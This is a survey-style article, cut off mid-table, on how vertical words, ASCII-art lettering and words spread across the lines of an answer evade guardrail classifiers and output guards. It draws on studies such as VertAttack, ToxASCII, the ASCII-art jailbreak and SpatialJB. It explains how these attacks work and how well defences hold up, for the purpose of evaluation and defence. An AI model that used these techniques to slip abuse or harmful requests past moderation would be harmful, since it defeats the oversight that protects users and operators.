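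When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 4,000 examples of turning grids into descriptions, its accuracy on questions about grids rose from 83.2% to 87.4%. Training it only to draw grids lowered its accuracy to 78.6%.

Lo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the problem isn't due to training alone. They trained a text model from 2025 to transpose grids of numbers (turn the rows into columns). It got 92.7% of 12×12 grids exactly right but only 0.8% of 20×20 grids, even though in each case it had trained on grids of that size. A related model that received the grids as images still got 90.8% of the largest grids right. The researchers point out that the two models also differed in other ways, including how they had learned to process their input, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of flattening alone.

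A score of 0.8% also sounds worse than it is, because a single mistake among the 400 entries of a 20×20 grid makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes were independent, a model that copied 98.8% of entries correctly would get only about 0.8% of grids fully right. This is only a rough guide, since the mistakes clustered towards the lower right. A guard detecting a short word would need to line up only a handful of characters.

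These results suggest that, at least for small layouts, models miss vertically arranged words because of their training rather than a fixed limit of the architecture. Flattening makes vertical relations between characters hard to recover, and the difficulty grows as the page gets wider. Models can learn to overcome some of this difficulty, but ordinary safety training does not teach them to.

Apart from any gaps in their training data, guards may miss hidden words because they give a verdict before they can write those words out. Li, Wang and colleagues print one answer in which GPT-4, after seeing worked examples, wrote each vertical word horizontally with its letters in brackets and then rebuilt the phrase. This put the words back into the sequence in their familiar form, and the model classified the sentence correctly. Llama Guard 4 normally can't do this, because its first output is the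 verdict. Training it on more vertical text might not help much unless it could also write out the words before deciding. To test this, researchers could train copies of one guard with and without such layouts, and let half of each group spell out any hidden words before answering.

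## Words written vertically

Nobody seems to have tested vertical words on a guardrail classifier, but two studies from 2024 measured their effect on other classifiers. Rusert attacked small models that were each trained for one task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Li, Wang and colleagues then tested general-purpose language models on similar tasks. In both studies, writing a few words vertically in an otherwise normal text greatly reduced accuracy. Where the results report missed toxic comments and false alarms separately, all the extra errors were toxic comments classified as harmless.

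### An attack with several chances

VertAttack, Rusert's method, uses a classifier's feedback to choose which words to write vertically. It deletes each word in turn to find the one that most affects the classifier's confidence in the right label. In "The soup was delicious", that would probably be "delicious". The attack writes that word vertically and checks the label again. If the label is still right, it moves on to another word, and it stops once the classifier gets the label wrong.

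The four classifiers, BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, are small language models from around 2019, in versions trained for a single task each. Rusert used up to 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, though not every classifier on every dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the classifiers:

| Dataset | Task | Normal text | Feedback from the same classifier | Feedback from another classifier |
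|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news story | 94–95% | 5–20% | 26–87% |
| SST-2 | Film review: positive or negative | 92–94% | 13% | 47–58% |
| CoLA | Sentence: grammatical or not | 81–86% | 1–16% | 20–46% |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 86–92% | 32–36% | 61–68% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Film review: positive or negative | 85–89% | 7–26% | 40–56% |

RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2, for example, fell from 94% to 13%. That is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels because the attack keeps altering each review until the label is wrong.

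The last column better shows how vertical words affect classifiers in general, because the attack chose its words using one classifier and Rusert tested the result on another. On both sets of film reviews, the scores are close to chance. The scores on CoLA are even lower, possibly because breaking up a word makes a grammatical sentence look ungrammatical.

An attacker needs the guard's scores to get the first kind of feedback. Anyone who downloads Llama Guard 4 can get its scores, so an operator who uses that model should plan for the stronger attack.

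Rusert also compared VertAttack with two earlier methods on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. BERT-ATTACK replaces words with other words, and TextBugger changes the letters within them. Averaged over all nine combinations of three classifiers, accuracy was 36.6% under VertAttack, 47.5% under BERT-ATTACK and 63.2% under TextBugger. (The individual scores printed for TextBugger average 59.6%, apparently because two of them repeat BERT-ATTACK's, but the ranking is the same either way.)

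BERT-ATTACK was stronger when it got feedback from the classifier it was attacking, cutting accuracy to 9.5% compared with VertAttack's 15.7%. VertAttack did better overall because its texts also misled other classifiers, which scored 47% on them and 66.5% on BERT-ATTACK's. The reason may be that a replacement word exploits a quirk of one classifier, while all the classifiers have trouble with vertical words.

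The test closest to moderation used 260 offensive posts. Three classifiers caught 77% to 78% of the posts in their normal form. After the attack, each caught about 1% or fewer when the attack had used that classifier's feedback, and 13% to 28% when it had used feedback from a different classifier. The test included only offensive posts, so it could not measure the false positive rate.

### Random letters and images

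Rusert's crowdworkers handled the same kind of text far better than the classifiers did. They correctly classified 77 of 100 altered reviews, compared with 81 of the originals. Regrouping the letters by column before classification restored most of the lost accuracy, bringing the three classifiers to between 84% and 87%.

Rusert then put random letters in some of the blank spaces around the vertical words. After regrouping, BERT scored 76% with 5% of the spaces filled, 40% with 30% filled, and 28% with 60% filled. The random letters made little difference to a classifier that didn't regroup the letters, because the vertical words already caused errors.

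At 30%, the filler confused people too, and only 47 of 100 majority votes were right. Rusert argues that the text stays readable because, for 83% of the reviews, at least one of the three crowdworkers was right. But if all three had tossed coins, at least one would have been right 87.5% of the time. Individually, the crowdworkers were right about 51% of the time, down from 72% without filler. Rusert didn't test people at the lower rates, so a smaller amount of filler may hamper regrouping but leave the words legible.

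The attack also depends on the website, because some sites delete extra spaces and line breaks, which destroys the columns for people too. An attacker could avoid this by posting the text as an image, so Rusert converted altered reviews to images and back to text with extraction software. When the feedback came from the classifier under attack, this conversion raised accuracy from 7–14% to 36–41%. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 53%.

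The extraction software probably changed small details of texts that the attack had fitted closely to one classifier, rather than repairing the columns. On texts fitted to a different classifier, accuracy was between 44% and 50% both before and after the conversion.

### Twelve language models, one attempt each

Li and colleagues tested whether much larger models share the weakness, using twelve from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba. Newer models have since replaced all twelve. The researchers kept four of Rusert's datasets and swapped the news stories for online comments, some of them toxic. They took 100 texts from each dataset. GPT-4o-mini picked the four most important words in each text, or two in CoLA's short sentences, and the researchers wrote those words vertically.

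The attack made only one attempt per text and got no feedback from the model under test, so a model that could no longer tell the two labels apart would score about 50%. Many came close to that. Accuracy fell by 25 to 40 percentage points in 43 of the 60 combinations of model and dataset. On the toxic comments, GPT-4o fell from 91% to 60%. Size gave no protection, since the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 both fell from 88% to 58%.

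The losses on QNLI were smaller, between 16 and 26 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of a sentence often still shows whether it answers the question. With only 100 texts per test, any single score could be off by about 10 points either way, but chance can't explain large losses across every model.

Accuracy fell as the researchers turned more words vertical, then levelled off once most of the important words were vertical. Rusert, by contrast, had found that BERT was more accurate on texts with a larger share of vertical words. The difference probably comes from VertAttack's stopping rule. The attack keeps altering words only while the classifier still gets the label right, so the most heavily altered texts are those that were hardest to attack.

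Li and colleagues also had three graduate students label the texts in both forms. Their average accuracy on the toxic comments was 95.0% for normal text and 95.3% with vertical words, and the differences were similarly small on the other three datasets they labelled. Each student labelled every text twice, so memory may have helped, although the researchers shuffled the order.

### When the errors go one way

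An accuracy of about 60% on toxic comments suggests a classifier that is wrong fairly often in both directions. The breakdown that Li and colleagues give for 50 toxic and 50 harmless comments is worse than that for a moderator:

| Form of the comments | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| With vertical words | 14 of 50 (28%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

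The model missed 29 more toxic comments and flagged two fewer harmless ones. Tossing a coin would have caught more of the toxic comments but also flagged half the harmless ones.

We would expect this pattern if the model failed to read the vertical words. A comment is often toxic because of one or two words and looks harmless without them, but a harmless comment seldom looks toxic after losing a few words. The drop in accuracy on SST-2 film reviews was similarly uneven, from 91% to 24% on negative reviews but only from 93% to 85% on positive ones.

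An operator could easily overlook this failure. People complain when a guard blocks their harmless messages, but someone who gets an insult past it has no reason to report the mistake. The guard's flags would also still look trustworthy, since in the test 43 of 47 flags were correct for normal comments and 14 of 16 for comments with vertical words. If users switched to vertical insults, the operator would see fewer flags and might conclude that users had become more polite. To notice the problem, the operator would have to run toxic texts with vertical words through the guard and count the misses.

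The 28% detection rate comes from 50 toxic comments, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%, though even 42% is far below 86%. Li and colleagues don't name the model behind the breakdown, and its overall scores of 89% and 62% match none of the twelve models in their main results. The model also wasn't a dedicated guard. A guard trained on toxic language might flag more of the comments from the words that remain, or it might rely even more on the missing words.

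### Reasoning, instructions and examples

Asking the models to think step by step raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across all 60 combinations. Only GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B improved on all five datasets, and their gains of 1 to 6 points were small compared with the accuracy they had lost. GPT-3.5 got worse on three datasets, by as much as 10 points. In a printed example, GPT-4 reasons at length without connecting the letters of the vertical words, and then guesses the label. The extra steps didn't help because it was reasoning about a sentence without its key words.

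The researchers tested an explicit instruction separately. It told the model that some words in the text ran vertically, and asked it to find them, rebuild the sentence and then give the label. In another test, they put three worked examples in the prompt, each with a handwritten analysis that rebuilt the vertical words before judging the sentence. They report these gains for two of the models, added here to the scores from the main experiment:

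| Model and dataset | Normal text | Vertical words | With the instruction | With three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on SST-2 | 93% | 65% | 67% | 80% |
| GPT-4 on Rotten Tomatoes | 93% | 64% | 72% | 90% |

GPT-4o also came close to its original accuracy when given examples. GPT-3.5 improved so little with the instruction that the gain could be due to chance, and even GPT-4's 8-point gain is modest for a test of 100 texts.

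The examples didn't change GPT-4 itself, so it must already have been able to read vertical words. It seems to have lacked a procedure for rebuilding them before judging the sentence, which the examples supplied. The examples also showed the model how to classify reviews, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether three ordinary reviews would have helped as much. But GPT-4 already scored 93% on normal text without examples, so it probably had little to learn about the task.

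Ability mattered more for the weaker models. Even with examples, GPT-3.5 remained 13 points below its original accuracy. Examples raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by about 19 points on each of two datasets and Llama 3.1 8B's by about 15, less than GPT-4's 26. Gemma and Llama are close in size to WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, so examples might also restore only part of a guard's accuracy.

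Adding examples to a guard's template would have drawbacks that the study didn't measure. Li and colleagues note that each task needs its own examples, and a guard would have to process them with every message. All the test texts contained vertical words, but almost none of a chatbot's messages do. A guard given three examples of hidden words might wrongly detect them in sums and timetables, which would raise its false positive rate. Training the guard on vertical text would avoid the long prompt, but Li and colleagues lacked the data and computing power to try it.

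### Models since 2025

No one appears to have directly repeated either study on newer models. Newer models might do better, since many are trained to reason at length before answering, even without a prompt asking them to. Such a model might work out the procedure that GPT-4 needed to see in examples. In tests on related tasks, though, this kind of reasoning has helped inconsistently.

In the closest of these tests, *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) measured models' performance as a growing share of the words in a text was broken into fragments. Performance fell at first, then recovered when every word was in fragments. The proposed explanation is that models process whole words one way and separate characters another. If so, a sentence with a few vertical words among normal ones may be harder for a model to read than one written entirely in separate letters, because the model has to use both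 methods at once.

Thinking mode, in which a model reasons before it answers, improved GPT-5.2's results at every level of fragmentation but didn't remove the dip. It mostly didn't help Gemini 3.0 Flash. Both models were tested on detecting what was missing from legal documents, which is a very different task from moderation.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.5% to 75.8% with thinking on, a loss 1.6 times as large as with thinking off. Vertical words should be easier to recover than misspelled ones, because their letters are all present and in order. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a model will repair damaged words just because thinking is on.

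*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks involving individual characters. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without thinking and 81.9% with it. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on four tasks that the model could already do nearly perfectly. The suggested reason for Qwen's lower score is that long reasoning makes the answer format less consistent. If so, some of the lost points reflect badly formatted answers rather than misread characters.

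The word searches in *Stuck in the Matrix* are closer to reading down a column. On small grids, a moderate amount of thinking left a Claude model's score on three-letter words unchanged, raised its score on six-letter words from 30% to 35%, and lowered its score on nine-letter words from 80.5% to 72.2%. On the largest grids, the model found no words with thinking on. But searching a whole grid is harder than following one column that stands out from the surrounding text.

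Models that receive a page as an image can also have trouble with vertical words. In *CrossWordBench* (2025), such models extracted the "across" words from completed crosswords more accurately than the "down" words, and thinking mode made Claude 3.7 Sonnet worse at reading the grid. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Japanese documents often contain vertical text, which a model needs specific support to read. Giving a guard an image of the page might therefore not be enough for it to read vertical words.

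## Letters drawn with characters (ASCII art)

To read a vertical word, a model only has to put the letters back in order. But in ASCII art, each line contains only thin slices of several letters, so the model has to combine the lines to recognise the shapes. Studies from 2024 to 2026 mostly found that models do this badly, though some of the studies measured something other than reading.

Suppose a message contains the word HELLO drawn in number signs. A model might detect the ASCII art without identifying the word, or it might identify some or all of the letters. It might also classify the message as safe or unsafe without reading the word. A guard that flags every message it can't read will stop an insult drawn in ASCII art, but it will also stop a harmless message like this one.

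*Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) tests separately whether models notice ASCII art, read it and judge it to be toxic. Its benchmark, ToxASCII, contains 26 offensive phrases, each drawn in 269 existing fonts and two custom ones, for a total of 7,046 texts. The benchmark excludes fonts that build a letter out of copies of itself, such as a large S made of small ones, because a model could read the small letters in the ordinary order. Nine general-purpose language models took all three tests, while three moderation tools (Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3) took only the judgement test.

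In this scenario, the attacker insults other people on a forum, which Berezin and colleagues say already happens on Steam and Reddit. The readers are human, so the attack works even if no model can read the text.

### Noticing ASCII art

The researchers gave each model equal amounts of ASCII art and plain text and asked whether each item contained ASCII art. They averaged the F1 scores for the two answers, yes and no, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33. On ordinary fonts, seven of the nine models scored above 0.90.

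The two custom fonts were harder to notice. One fills the strokes of the large letters with harmless prose, and the other builds them from strings that tokenizers handle in an unusual way. Four of the models, all from 2024, had these scores:

| Model | Ordinary fonts | Filled with prose | Built from unusual strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
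| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

*Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains GPT-4o's score of 0.33. GPT-4o detected every example in ordinary fonts, with an F1 score of 0.99, but none filled with prose, presumably because it treated the filler as ordinary text with odd spacing. Gemma 2 still detected most examples of both kinds, so these fillings don't hide the art from every model.

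Since models detect ordinary ASCII art well, an operator could block all of it. This would rarely affect users of a customer service chatbot, because few customers have a reason to send any, but it would affect more users of a coding assistant, since programmers put large drawn titles and diagrams in their comments. The test's other items were plain text, so it didn't measure how often a model mistakes a table or a piece of code for ASCII art, and it can't be used to estimate how many harmless messages such a rule would block.

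### Reading the word

For their 2024 study, Jiang and colleagues built a test of how well models read ASCII art. They drew the 26 letters and ten digits in 234 fonts, which gave 8,424 single characters, and added 8,000 sequences of two to four characters in ten fonts. Among the 2023 models tested, GPT-4 scored highest, but its scores were still low. No other model family read even 1% of the sequences correctly.

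Worked examples and step-by-step instructions made little difference with ASCII art, although examples had helped GPT-4 a great deal with vertical words. GPT-4 seems to have lacked the ability to recognize letters drawn this way.

A model may read one font well even if its average accuracy across many fonts is low. Yang and colleagues drew random sequences of four to ten letters in 20 fonts and tested four small models from 2024. Llama-3-8B read 64.5% of the sequences exactly in one font, but few or none in many others. Mistral 7B read only 16% in that font. An attacker can test fonts on harmless words and choose one that the target model reads well, while a guardrail classifier has to handle any font the attacker chooses.

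Berezin and colleagues tested whether models could read ASCII art by asking them to write out the hidden phrase. None of the models got any phrase right, and they often answered "hello" or "hello world". The researchers take this as a sign that the models had seen ASCII art in training without learning to read it. That seems likely, since "hello world" is a common example text. But every phrase in the test was offensive, so a model that read one might have avoided repeating it. Using harmless phrases would measure reading ability more fairly.

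Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, measured how well newer models read ASCII art, to see whether it could serve as a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from bots. Chong drew 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 fonts and gave them to the models both as text and as images. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their accuracy was essentially zero in both forms.

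The models did recover some characters. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, gave answers that were on average 39% similar to the correct string when given text and 55% similar when given an image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19% on text.

A test that requires up to 15 correct characters in a row is very strict. If a model has a 55% chance of reading each character correctly, and all the lengths were equally common, it would get about two of the 500 strings right. The same model would read about 9% of four-letter words. With text input, at 39% per character, it would read about 2%. Real words should be somewhat easier, because a model can use its vocabulary to fill in a missing letter.

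Chong used the models' default thinking settings for the main test. In a separate trial with a very simple example, Gemini 3 Pro took over 145 seconds at its highest thinking setting and got one character right. This is only one example, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may read ASCII art better.

Models seem to have more trouble with drawn letters than with typed layouts in general. *VisGym* (2026) presented four kinds of puzzle either as images or as typed characters. GPT-5 did much better with typed characters on most of them, often with three to four times the success rate. The exception was a matchstick-equation puzzle whose typed version used ASCII lettering. All the models did substantially better on that puzzle with images, and *VisGym* suggests this is because the lettering has irregular shapes and spacing.

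Models also recognise pictures drawn with characters better than words drawn the same way. *ASCIIBench* asked models to choose one of four labels for each picture. With text input, GPT-4o chose correctly about 75% of the time and GPT-5-mini about 61% (chance is 25%). With image input, both scored about 77%. A model can often identify a cat from its ears or whiskers, especially when the other choices are things like an aeroplane or a boat. To read the word CAT, it has to identify all three letters without a list of choices. A good score on pictures is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail classifier could read an insult drawn with characters.

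### Judging the message

Berezin and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on all ten language models in the 2024 version of ToxASCII. An attack succeeds when a model labels an offensive phrase as harmless. The 2025 version changed some of the models. On ordinary fonts, the ASR was 100% for seven of the nine language models and all three moderation tools, even though the language models were instructed to flag borderline messages. The other two language models were Llama 3.2, at 43%, and Phi-3.5, at 0%.

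Phi-3.5 looks immune, with the lowest attack success rate in the study, because it flagged nearly every message, including the harmless ones. It was the least useful moderator tested: its F1 score on the same test was 0.34, and a model that gave the same answer to everything would have scored 0.33. Berezin and colleagues report no separate false positive rates, so the problem is visible only in the F1 scores.

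The researchers also disguised the phrases in simpler ways:

| System | ASCII art | Extra spaces | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| Perspective API | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 100% | 60% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 92% | 92% |

GPT-4o's results are the clearest evidence that ASCII art in particular defeats moderation, because the model caught every phrase with extra spaces and most of the misspelled ones. Llama Guard 3 missed almost everything that wasn't in standard spelling, so its failure on ASCII art adds little to that evidence. An operator who used it to moderate insults would have had to deal with misspellings first.

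Hua and West (2026), in *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, tested newer models, but their task combined reading a word with judging it. They showed eight models images of offensive English and Chinese words drawn with different characters, asked what emotion each image expressed, and counted "negative" as detection. At full size, Gemini 3 Flash detected 60% of the English words drawn in solid blocks, but none of those drawn in capital letters or harmless English words. With the same change in characters, the detection rate of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, fell from 55% to zero.

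Detection usually improved as the images got smaller, probably because the filler blurred and left only the large shapes. Across all models, sizes and both languages, detection averaged 45% for solid blocks and 6% for strokes made of English words.

Hua and West argue that only a model that had read the large word would answer "negative", because the filler was harmless. But they showed the models no harmless words drawn in the same way, so a model that called every strange image negative would have scored well. One of the fillers also used the symbols that stand for swearing in comics, which could have led a model to answer "negative" without reading the word. Conversely, a model might have read an offensive word and still called the image neutral.

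The drop in Gemini's score between fillings is better evidence than any single score. Gemini classified most of the large words as negative when solid blocks made their shapes clear. It failed on the same large words when the strokes were made of harmless words, so the filling must have caused the failure, whether by hiding the large word or by leading Gemini to classify the image as pleasant.

### Answering a request without reading the word

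When an attacker sends ASCII art to a chatbot, a model has to understand it. The jailbreak of Jiang and colleagues draws the words most likely to trigger a refusal as ASCII art and leaves the rest of the request in plain text. If the target model can't read the drawn word, it shouldn't be able to give a harmful answer, yet the models that Jiang and colleagues tested often did:

| Model (all from 2023) | Single characters read | Short sequences read | ASR |
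|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 3% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Gemini Pro | 13% | 0.3% | 76% |
| Claude 2 | 11% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 0.4% | 20% |

The attack success rate (ASR) counts only answers that GPT-4, as judge, gave the highest harmfulness score. When Jiang and colleagues sent the same requests in plain text, the average ASR was 1%. Reading ability can't explain the differences between the models, since GPT-4 read the ASCII art best and attacks on it had one of the lowest success rates.

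Jiang and colleagues explain that a model can infer the word from the rest of the request. Asked "How do I stop my ____ from chewing the sofa?", most people would guess "dog" or "puppy" and could give useful advice without seeing the word. If they could also make out a D at the start, they would be fairly sure of "dog". The reading tests used single characters and random sequences, so a model could not use context or the letters it recognized to guess the rest. A model that fails almost all of those tests might therefore still work out a familiar word in a sentence.

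The attack does seem to work better when the model can read the drawn letters. When Jiang and colleagues used fonts that the models read less well, the average ASR fell from 52% to 38%. It fell to 31% when they stacked the letters vertically, which they suspect made the letters harder to recognise. Yang and colleagues similarly found that harmful answers increased with recognition on Llama-3-8B. These results suggest that the model infers much of the word from context and that the art helps confirm it.

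A more direct test would replace the art with a blank in one condition and with a meaningless scribble of the same size in another. If the blank worked as well as the art, the model's ability to read the art would add nothing to the attack. If the scribble worked better than the blank, the art would be distracting the model from refusing, whatever it spelled. Neither study includes these comparisons in its main results.

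Context can help the target model identify the disguised word only when the rest of the sentence narrows it down. "How do I draw a ____?" could end in almost anything, so the model may answer the wrong question. GPT-4 complied with 98% of the disguised requests, but only 32% of its answers received the highest score. Wrong guesses probably explain some of that gap, though cautious or vague answers would also have lost points.

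An input guard has the same context and could also guess the word, but a guess is a poor basis for blocking a message. "How do I kill a ____?" might be about a weed, a Python process or a person. A guard that assumes the harmful meaning will block harmless questions, whereas a wrong guess by the target model produces a useless answer.

An output guard has an easier job than an input guard, because once the target model has decoded the drawn word, it normally answers in ordinary prose with nothing hidden. ASCII art therefore hides a harmful request to a chatbot less effectively than it hides an insult on a forum, where the drawn word itself is the harmful content.

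### Filters, rewriting and guards

Jiang and colleagues tried three defences that don't involve reading the art. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, which may include rows of symbols. In paraphrasing, a model rewrites the prompt before the target model receives it, which can destroy the drawing. Retokenization cuts the prompt into different tokens.

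Yang and colleagues tested the same three and added two guards, Meta's Llama Guard and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety. Their own jailbreak works like the earlier one but first uses harmless text to find the presentation that a target model reads best. The table gives average success rates, with the right-hand column calculated from their separate results for seven models:

| Defence | Jiang and colleagues: five models from 2023 | Yang and colleagues: seven models from 2024 and early 2025 |
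|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 35% |
| Perplexity filter | 50% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | 39% | 29% |
| Retokenization | 52% | 27% |
| Llama Guard | Not tested | 23% |
| Azure Content Safety | Not tested | 22% |

No defence came close to stopping the attack. The two guards did best, but were only a few points better than changes that don't involve judging content.

Some defences also backfired on individual models, which the averages don't show. In the 2024 study, paraphrasing cut the rate on Claude 2 from 52% to 8% but raised it on Llama 2 from 20% to 30%. Retokenization raised it on GPT-4 from 32% to 56%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra spaces created a new font that was even less likely to trigger a refusal. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, so a change of a few points could be chance, but GPT-4's increase amounts to 12 more harmful answers.

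Yang and colleagues used 160 requests per model. The effect of the guards varied widely:

| Target model | No defence | Llama Guard | Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 14% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 33% | 29% |
| Qwen2 7B | 29% | 16% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 37% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25% | 11% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61% | 38% | 36% |

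These reductions don't show that either guard could read ASCII art. An input guard might have flagged a request because of the words still in plain text, and an output guard would have seen the harmful answer in full. The results don't separate the effects of input and output guarding.

Llama Guard's success may have depended on more than the prompt. Yang and colleagues reused the presentation they had chosen for Llama 3 8B on GPT-4o, so both models received essentially the same prompts. Llama Guard removed about half of the successful attacks on Llama 3 but only about a tenth of those on GPT-4o. Perhaps the guard was checking answers, and GPT-4o's were harder to recognise as harmful. Or perhaps GPT-4o had already refused most of the requests that the guard could recognise.

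The comparison of defences used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each defence would block. For instance, a perplexity filter might reject a title that a programmer drew in ASCII art as readily as an attack.

### Training models to read the letters

If models can't read ASCII art because they have seen too little of it, training should help. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 60% of their single ASCII-art characters and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 72%, but the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score fell only from 72% to 64%. On 50 requests, that is four answers, which could easily be chance.

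The small effect isn't surprising. If the trained model read each letter independently with 72% accuracy, it would read only about a quarter of four-letter words correctly. Its developers had already trained it to refuse dangerous requests in ordinary text, but the new training covered only letter recognition, so it didn't teach the model to refuse when it did read a word.

In their 2024 version, Berezin and colleagues also measured whether training on ASCII art improved judgement. They first trained Llama 3.1 on five phrases, both whole and split into single words, drawn in various fonts and labelled with the plain text. The model learned these phrases but did poorly on others. The researchers then reorganised the training data, keeping the phrases constant and varying the fonts. This worked much better, and the model could now handle fonts that weren't in its training data, though it still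 did poorly on new phrases.

After 20 passes through the training data, the ASR fell from 100% to 35% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and to 18% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers then tested the larger model on their two custom fonts, which weren't in the training data, and the ASR was 96% for each.

These results suggest that the models learned to recognise particular phrases by their outlines rather than by reading the letters. That would explain why a new font weakened the defence less than a new phrase did, and why unfamiliar fillings made the training almost useless. The models might also have learned to flag ASCII art in general. Berezin and colleagues report no false positive rate for the trained models, so the low success rates could partly come from over-flagging, as with Phi-3.5.

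Recognising known phrases could still be useful on a forum, where people tend to reuse the same insults. A moderator could draw common slurs in hundreds of fonts and train a classifier on them. This would work less well for a chatbot, because a dangerous request can involve any of thousands of chemicals, weapons or names, and the classifier would need to recognise drawn words that were not in its training data.

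For custom fonts whose letters are built from unusual strings, the researchers recommend splitting the strings into ordinary characters before the model receives them. This turns the text back into ordinary ASCII art, which a model would still have to read. For fonts whose letters are filled with prose, they turned the text into an image and used text-extraction software. Shrinking or blurring the image can make the filler unreadable and leave only the large letters.

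They tried two such programs, Tesseract and EasyOCR, and found that both sometimes got a word right but were inconsistent across fonts and phrases. The 2025 version, however, reports that neither program could reconstruct the phrases or even the large letters, and that both extracted isolated marks such as slashes and vertical bars. Hand-written pattern-matching rules failed even on simple cases, because ASCII artists don't follow a common layout.

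Blurring the filler can also hide harmful text written in it. For example, someone could draw HELLO in large letters made up of insults, and a guard that checked only the large letters would detect only a greeting. Berezin and colleagues therefore recommend checking the filler and the large letters separately.

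## Words scattered across the lines of a model's answer

Even when a request is drawn in ASCII art, an output guard can normally read the model's answer. Mou and colleagues designed SpatialJB to get past that check. The user asks the target model to place certain words at set positions in its answer, with harmless filler around them.

Mou and colleagues posted a preprint on January 14, 2026. A longer version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added two guards and two rival attacks. In both versions, they report that the attack nearly always works on unprotected models and usually gets past guards. The results for one of the two tasks largely support this, with exceptions that the abstract leaves out. The results for the other task have a problem serious enough that they shouldn't count as evidence yet.

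### An insult to Mondays

Suppose an operator forbids its chatbot to insult Mondays, and a user gets it to write this:

```
Mondays bring fresh coffee and new plans.
Are there many better ways to start?
Terrible weather can't spoil the walk in.
```

The first words of the lines form the sentence "Mondays are terrible". Read normally, the text is cheerful, and a guard would probably pass it because the only harsh word describes the weather. SpatialJB also places words at the ends or middles of lines, at the corners of the text, or along a diagonal, and it has one format in which the words have no fixed place.

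The researchers tested seven target models: GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and a Claude model. Newer models have since replaced all of them. It isn't entirely clear which versions they used. The tables list "GPT4" and "Claude", and the preprint gives no version number for Claude. An appendix to the ICML version lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, next to the same scores.

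The hidden messages came from four public collections of hateful or offensive text. One contains 24,783 labelled tweets, and another has more than 40,000 examples annotated by experts. Language models wrote the text in the third, and the fourth adds subtler insults, such as remarks about body shape. The target model had to reproduce a harmful sentence in the requested layout for the repetition task, or condense harmful content and then lay out the result for the summary task.

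Three of the five output guards appeared earlier: Llama Guard 4, the OpenAI Moderation API and Perspective API, which counted a text as harmful if it scored 0.5 or more. The ICML version adds WildGuard and HarmAug, a guard trained with synthetic variations of harmful text to better catch paraphrases and disguises.

### What counted as a success

Software first extracted the words from the positions where the message should be and checked whether they were harmful. The guard under test then classified the whole answer. An attempt succeeded only if the words were harmful and the guard labeled the answer safe. With the text about Mondays, the software would find the forbidden insult at the beginnings of the lines, and the attempt would succeed if the guard returned "safe". For the tests without a guard, presumably only the extracted words mattered.

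This is a better test than counting refusals, because a garbled message such as "Mondays are terrific" counts as a failure. But the procedure can't work as described for the format with no fixed positions, so those answers must have needed some other check.

The tables also don't include results for the same sentences in plain text, so it's hard to say how many of the guards' misses are due to the layout. If Llama Guard 4 did as well on these sentences as in Meta's own test, it would have missed about 31% of them in plain text. It missed about 90% of them in the six formats, so the layout probably made a large difference, but a smaller one than the raw scores suggest.

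A more important limitation is that the repetition task gives the attacker no new information, because the message is already in the prompt. The harm is that the chatbot displays abuse, which matters if it posts in a public forum or if someone circulates a screenshot to embarrass the operator. A model that can copy an insult into a layout might still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, or might make mistakes when it has to compose a long answer and arrange the words at the same time.

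The ICML version prints a few answers that hide dangerous instructions, in demonstrations that combine SpatialJB with other attacks, but it gives no success rate for them. Brackets also mark the hidden words, so these examples depend more on the brackets than on the layout. Anyone, including a defender, could join all the lines and still find the instructions by reading only the bracketed words.

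### Five guards, seven models

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the repetition task, averaged here over the six formats:

| Target model | No guard | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI | Perspective | WildGuard | HarmAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
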